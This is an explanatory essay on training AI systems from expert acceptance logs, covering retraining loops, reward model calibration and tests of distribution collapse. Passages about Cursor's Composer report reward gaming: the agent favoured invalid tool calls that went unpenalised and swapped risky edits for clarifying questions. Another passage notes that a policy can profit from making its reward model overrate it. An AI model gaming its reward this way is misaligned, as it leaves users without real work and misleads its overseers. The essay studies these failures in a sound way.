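Suppose that in one kind of case, a clinician working alone is correct 80% of the time. The system's advice is correct 60% of the time, and the clinician accepts it 90% of the time whether or not it is correct. With the advice, the clinician is correct in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62% of cases. Showing the advice earns an average threshold reward of 0.65 at t = 25%, although it lowers the clinician's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

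Buçinca and colleagues trained a system on the accuracy of the final decision instead. For each case, it chose between giving a full recommendation, giving a partial explanation and withholding the answer. In two online experiments, 316 and 964 participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. In both, participants made more accurate decisions with this system than with one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. The researchers could calculate this reward because they had designed the task and knew the right answers. Hospital logs rarely contain the right answers, and the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear.

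Outcome data have selective labels too. If an oncologist rejects a plan, nobody learns how the patient would have done with it. Comparing outcomes under accepted and rejected advice is also unreliable, because clinicians may reject advice mainly for their most complicated patients.

Software developers can follow up much sooner. GitHub counts the characters that programmers keep, and Cursor measures whether edits by its coding agent, Composer, remain in the code and whether users send dissatisfied replies. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on users' responses made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less common. These are better signs of quality than a keystroke, although code can also persist because nobody has noticed its faults.

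### Retraining on accepted outputs

A system that learns from its own logs changes the data it will learn from next. The simplest form of this loop needs no reward model. The system makes recommendations, an expert accepts some of them, and developers train the next version to imitate the accepted ones. If each round of training works perfectly,

new(y) ∝ old(y) · P(accepted | y)

One round gives the filtered model. After n rounds, the formula multiplies each output's base probability by the nth power of its acceptance probability. For the running example, with acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, the distribution changes as follows.

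| Rounds | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 48% | 20% | 64% |
| 2 | 46% | 45% | 9% | 71% |
| 5 | 77% | 22% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 0.003% | 89% |

Ten rounds produce the same distribution as RLHF with β = 0.1 and the logarithm of the acceptance probability as the reward. The system almost stops recommending options 2 and 3, even though every label it receives is correct and its acceptance rate rises each round.

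This narrowing happens because acceptance is a matter of degree. If the expert always accepted options 1 to 3, the distribution would stop changing after the first round. Developers could also prevent the narrowing by drawing new candidates from the original base model in every round and training only on those, since each round would then produce the filtered model. However, experts would see more recommendations that they reject.

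The loop can also change which cases enter the log. Cursor retrains Composer about every five hours, and Jackson and colleagues describe one failure in this process. Developers initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, training favoured invalid calls on tasks where the agent was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

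In the other failure, the agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of editing fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. A threshold reward has the same weakness if a system can replace a risky suggestion with another action that earns zero. Developers who set the reward for that action are therefore deciding how heavily to penalize unhelpfulness.

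### The effect that standard training leaves out

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a loop in which a policy produces outputs, people judge them, a reward model retrains on the judgements, and the policy trains against the new rewards.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) the reward model's parameters after it has retrained on that policy's outputs. The policy's objective J is the usual average reward minus the KL penalty. A small change in θ affects J in two ways:

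dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary gradient, computed with the reward model held fixed. The second, which standard training leaves out, is the effect of the policy's outputs on future rewards. Gauthier and colleagues call this effect *parameter steering*.

Suppose a reward model is too simple to distinguish two options with true values of 0.9 and 0.5, so it gives both the average of those values, weighted by how often the policy produces each option. If the policy produces them equally often, both get a reward of 0.7, and the ordinary gradient doesn't favor the better option. But if the policy produced the better option more often, the retrained reward model would give both a higher score. Including this effect in the gradient changes the rewards to the true values, 0.9 and 0.5.

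In general, each output's effective reward is

r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

Here I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when y gets slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g contains the rates at which the policy's average reward changes with those parameters. The added term is the inner product of I(y) and g, which measures how much producing y would raise the policy's future rewards.

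This helps in the example because the reward model's average score equals the average true value of the policy's outputs. The same is true of any reward model that has an adjustable constant and retrains to minimise squared error. A policy that takes the second term into account then maximises true value, even if the individual scores are wrong. The argument doesn't directly apply to comparisons, because they leave the constant undetermined. A policy could then benefit from making the reward model overestimate the value of its outputs, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the added term rewards this.

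For acceptance logs, "true value" means the chance of acceptance. The correction could fix a reward model that fits the labels badly, but the corrected model would still score a persuasive wrong recommendation higher than a correct one that people accept less often.

### The correction and its tests

Calculating I(y) exactly is impractical for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues approximate the added term by the effect of training on an output on that output's own score:

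−γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

U(y) is the true value, ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones. For example, if γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5, an output with a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.5 gets a corrected reward of 0.7.

Developers don't know U; if they did, they could train on it directly. A second version therefore estimates the error from how an output's score changed when developers last retrained the reward model. If the score fell, the earlier score was probably too high.

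The first test used outputs described by ten numbers, with a single best point. With a small reward model, standard training moved towards that point and then drifted away, while training with the known-value correction reached it. This held across five random seeds. Two simpler changes also largely eliminated the problem: using a larger reward model, and training the small one on every past output instead of the most recent 50. Training it on the last 500 did not reliably help.

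These results suggest that the loop does the most harm when the reward model is misspecified or forgets. A reward model that fits the true values perfectly has no errors to correct, so the added term is zero. Forgetting caused similar problems in GANs.

The second test trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds. A judge model then compared the trained model's answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with those from standard training.

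| Correction | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using known preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The version with known preferences used the true preferences to choose among candidate answers, which developers couldn't do in practice. The version with estimated preferences is realistic, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test, and each method had only one training run.

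The preferences came from another copy of the language model, not from people. This copy selected the answer it could predict better, while the final test scored answers on truthfulness. A higher win rate therefore doesn't directly show that the correction stopped the policy from exploiting errors in its reward model.

Hospitals could create similar loops. At the Toronto hospital, which adopted machine plans for prostate cancer, a model trained on later approvals would learn largely from an earlier model's plans. Oncologists would also become used to those plans. If they favour what is familiar, as Purdie suggested, their acceptance rate could rise even if the plans didn't improve. Gauthier and colleagues' correction doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the judges' standards stay fixed while the policy and reward model change.

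## How can one test whether the distributions match?

Neither a high acceptance rate nor a high pass@k shows that a policy still produces the full range of acceptable outputs, since a policy that always gives the same acceptable output scores 100% on both.

A steady training loss is no better evidence that the distributions match. If the past approvals contained options 2 and 3 equally often, the GAN that kept switching between them would return to a game value of −0.95 each time the discriminator caught up, so the loss would look constant while the generator switched forever. And if a discriminator can't distinguish the two options, a generator that produces only option 2 reaches the ideal value of −1.39. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, note that the loss can also diverge while the generator produces realistic images.

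### Checking predicted acceptance

A reward model that predicts acceptance is *calibrated* if experts accept about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8, and similarly for other scores. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort outputs into bins by predicted probability and compute

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) · |average prediction − share accepted|, summing over bins

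*RewardUQ* (2026) applies this measure to predicted preferences between two outputs. A comparison doesn't show whether either output is acceptable, so testing predicted acceptance requires accept-or-reject judgments of single outputs.

The outputs should be new, and the experts should have supplied no training labels. Otherwise the reward model could do well by learning those experts' personal leanings. The test also needs many verdicts. With 20 verdicts per bin and acceptance near 50%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 9 percentage points by chance. With 2,000 per bin, this falls to about 0.9 points.

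Results pooled across oncologists can hide large errors. In the earlier example, one oncologist accepted the first plan with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, while the other did the reverse. A reward model that predicts 0.6 for both plans has a pooled ECE of zero, but each prediction is off by 0.3 for both oncologists. Developers should split the results by oncologist, and also by setting, since the Toronto oncologists chose differently for past and new patients.

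Reward models also do better on some kinds of input than others. *DualEval* (2026) measured how often two reward models chose the answer that people had preferred, leaving out ties. The better one chose the preferred answer in 88% of mathematics pairs and 74% of coding pairs, and the other did so in 71% and 57%. *CHARM* (2025) found that a reward model overrated the answers of particular language models, so splitting the results by which model wrote the output is also useful.

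Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In the running example, the expert accepts half of the base model's recommendations, so a reward model that gives every option 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on them but can't separate good options from bad ones. Developers should therefore also check whether a reward model ranks good options above bad ones.

### Repeating the check on the trained policy

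A reward model that is calibrated on the base model's outputs may not stay calibrated once the policy is trained. Suppose it can't distinguish option 3 from option 4 and scores both at 0.42, the share of these outputs that the expert accepts when the base model produces them. If the trained policy produces option 4 but not option 3, the reward model still scores option 4 at 0.42, but the expert rejects it every time.

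*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this is a general problem for misspecified reward models. Once the policy moves away from the outputs in the training data, the reward estimate can stay wrong even with unlimited labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns, for the same reason, that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not reflect its accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

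*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) ran the check throughout training, comparing the reward with an answer key for all 25,600 answers that a language model with 1.7 billion parameters gave over 100 steps. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had found answers the reward overrated. The better reward only partly led to a better policy, since in 57% of groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left almost nothing to learn from. Repeating the check with expert verdicts would be much more expensive.

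Reward models also commonly overrate outputs. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that reward models for individual reasoning steps consistently overestimated the chance of success until the researchers recalibrated them. If a system returns the best of many candidates, developers should test the candidates it returns, because Rho and Lee found more false acceptances among such candidates.

### A reference sample from the filtered model

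Testing whether the policy matches its target distribution requires a sample from that target. If the target is the filtered model, *rejection sampling* provides this sample by drawing outputs from the base model and keeping those a judge accepts. One verdict per draw is enough even when acceptance is a matter of degree, because an output with an acceptance probability of 0.6 is kept 60% of the time.

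The average number of draws needed is the number of accepted samples wanted divided by the acceptance rate. At a rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 accepted samples takes about 100,000 draws. A program can check that many proofs, but oncologists can't review that many treatment plans. A reward model could do the filtering instead, but the test would then show only whether the policy's distribution matches the distribution of outputs the reward model accepts.

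Kruszewski and colleagues regard direct sampling from the filtered model as infeasible, but a test needs only a limited sample for selected inputs. That sample will still miss rare outputs. For example, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the filtered model has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 accepted samples.

If developers can read both models' probabilities, the reference gives a direct estimate of forward KL:

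forward KL ≈ average of log[base(y) / (Z · policy(y))] over the accepted samples

Z is the share of draws that the judge accepted. The opening section described a policy that recommends option 1 once in a thousand cases. The estimate for that policy would be close to 0.89, because about 200 of 1,000 reference samples would be option 1, and each would add log 200, or 5.3, to the sum. Near-collapse is therefore easy to detect even if no output sampled from the policy is option 1.

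### Precision and recall

Other tests need only samples. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argues that a single score can't distinguish poor outputs from missing ones. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines *precision* as the share of the model's outputs that fall within the range of the reference, and *recall* as the share of reference outputs that fall within the model's range. A collapsed model has high precision and low recall.

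Images almost never repeat exactly, so the range has to be estimated. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a pre-trained network to convert each image into a list of features, then drew a sphere around those features that reached the third-nearest neighbour in the same sample. They used 50,000 images from each source, and the spheres for each source together formed its estimated range. When they restricted StyleGAN's random inputs as far as possible, recall fell to zero while precision stayed high.

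*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their pre-trained counterparts.

This form of recall counts an output as covered however rarely the model produces it. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested it on artificial data with ten clusters. The metric passed when nine clusters disappeared one at a time, but failed when all nine became rarer together. Outliers can also make reference outputs look covered when the model produces nothing like them, because an isolated output has distant neighbours and therefore a large sphere.

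Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of such measures, and all of them failed many simple checks. None could reliably show whether a model is good in absolute terms, rather than better than another model. None passed a check where the two distributions differed in one dimension and matched in many others. The measures could likewise miss a treatment plan with the wrong dose to a single organ. Räisä and colleagues agree that an imperfect measure can still be useful if its known failures don't apply to the case at hand.

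### Training a new classifier

A GAN's discriminator learns alongside the generator and may share its blind spots. The *classifier two-sample test* trains a new classifier after the policy is finished. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label equal numbers of reference outputs and policy outputs by source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
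3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare this with 50%, the expected accuracy if the distributions match.

The best possible accuracy is 1/2 plus half the total variation distance. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the test set has n outputs, the chance of detecting the mismatch at the 5% significance level is about

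Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true accuracy of 60%, 100 test outputs detect the mismatch 64% of the time and 200 detect it 89% of the time.

The classifier should be given the input as well as the output. Suppose the target in each of two cases is half option 2 and half option 3, but the policy always recommends option 2 in the first case and option 3 in the second. The pooled outputs match the target exactly, but a classifier that is also given the case can reach 75% accuracy.

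A policy may pass the test only because the classifier is weak. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) reduces this problem by ranking each policy output's classifier score among the scores of a fresh reference sample. If the distributions match, every rank is equally likely, however poor the classifier is. In a toy example, moving the classifier's boundary away from its best position quickly ruined the ordinary test but hardly affected the rank-based one. The rank-based test failed only when the scores carried almost no information about the difference between the distributions.

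One version of the test needs a fresh reference sample for every output. Testing 100 outputs against 50 references each would take 5,000 accepted samples, which means about 500,000 draws if 1% are accepted. A second version needs no more samples than the ordinary test.

The test can also be too sensitive. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that the classifier's accuracy can be surprisingly high for models that seem good. For example, if a policy ends every recommendation with a full stop and the reference does so half the time, a classifier can reach 75% accuracy even if the recommendations don't otherwise differ.

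Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared language models' outputs without training a classifier in *Model Equality Testing*. Their test compares how often two texts have the same token at the same position when they come from the same set of outputs and when they come from different sets. With an average of ten outputs per prompt, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or watermarking. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as serving something different from Meta's released Llama models.

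This test can miss differences that matter for acceptability. Suppose strings are three symbols long, with three possible symbols, and a checker accepts only those whose first and last symbols match. If the target contains the 9 acceptable strings equally often and the policy produces all 27 possible strings equally often, each symbol appears a third of the time at each position in both. The measured distance is then zero, although the checker would reject two thirds of the policy's outputs.

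### Counting duplicates

The birthday test needs no reference sample. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) draw s outputs from a model, use an automatic measure to find the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs for duplicates by eye. They estimate the *support*, the number of different outputs the model can produce, at about s² if samples of size s often contain a duplicate.

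The reasoning is the same as for shared birthdays. With N equally likely outputs, the chance that s independent draws are all different is about e^(−s²/2N). This equals one half when

s = √(2N · log 2) ≈ 1.18√N

For N = 10,000, a sample of about 118 has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The s² rule then gives an estimate of about 13,900 for N, which is about 40% too high but the right order of magnitude.

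Arora and Zhang found that a standard GAN trained on over 200,000 photographs of faces produced a duplicate in about half of all batches of 400, which suggests that it can generate around 160,000 different faces. A mixture of three generators did no better. Another design needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which gives an estimate of about a million faces. Larger discriminators increased variety, as the theory of limited discriminators suggests, until the gains levelled off.

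The estimate assumes that all outputs are equally likely. Suppose one output has a probability of 10% and the rest is spread over a huge number of others. Twenty draws then contain a duplicate about 61% of the time, and the rule gives a support of only 400. Arora and Zhang reply that such concentration would itself be a failure in a GAN. It might not be a failure in the filtered model, because the base model may give one standard answer far more often than others, and a perfect policy would repeat it just as often. Comparing the policy's duplicates with those in a reference sample of the same size is safer.

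The number of duplicates hardly changes when a policy loses rare outputs. If a million rare outputs together make up 1% of the target, a policy could drop all of them and produce duplicates at almost the same rate. The test also depends on recognising duplicates, which Arora and Zhang couldn't do reliably with blurry images. With text, someone has to decide whether two wordings count as the same output.

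### The tests on five recommendations

With the filtered model as the target, and unlimited samples, the tests give these results in the running example.

| Policy | Acceptance rate | Recall | Best classifier accuracy | Chance that two outputs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 100% | 50% | 36% |
| Always option 2 | 100% | 44% | 78% | 100% |
| (0.001, 0.500, 0.499, 0, 0) | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
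| Equal thirds | 100% | 100% | 57% | 33% |
| Base model | 50% | 100% | 75% | 22% |

(Precision equals the acceptance rate here.)

The acceptance rate detects neither collapsed policy. Recall detects the policy that always recommends option 2, but not the one that almost never recommends option 1. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from that policy, there is a 63% chance that option 1 appears at least once, which makes estimated recall 100%. Otherwise, estimated recall is 80%.

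The classifier detects both collapsed policies, but it also flags the equal-thirds policy, which has lost none of the acceptable options. Counting duplicates separates these cases, because two samples match more often under either collapsed policy than under the filtered model, and less often under equal thirds. But a policy that gave the filtered model's three probabilities to options 1, 4 and 5 would have the same 36% chance of a match as the filtered model, so the acceptance rate must also be checked. With only five options, counting how often each one appears would be better than any of these tests, which become useful when outputs are too varied to list.

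None of these figures shows whether training has settled. To check this, developers can run a two-sample test on outputs from two stages of training. If the policy switched between options 2 and 3 from one stage to the next, a classifier could tell the stages apart with 100% accuracy. Pooling the outputs would hide the switch, because recall would be 80% for the pool but only 44% for one stage and 36% for the other. Two stages that match may both have collapsed, so the final policy also has to pass a test against the reference.
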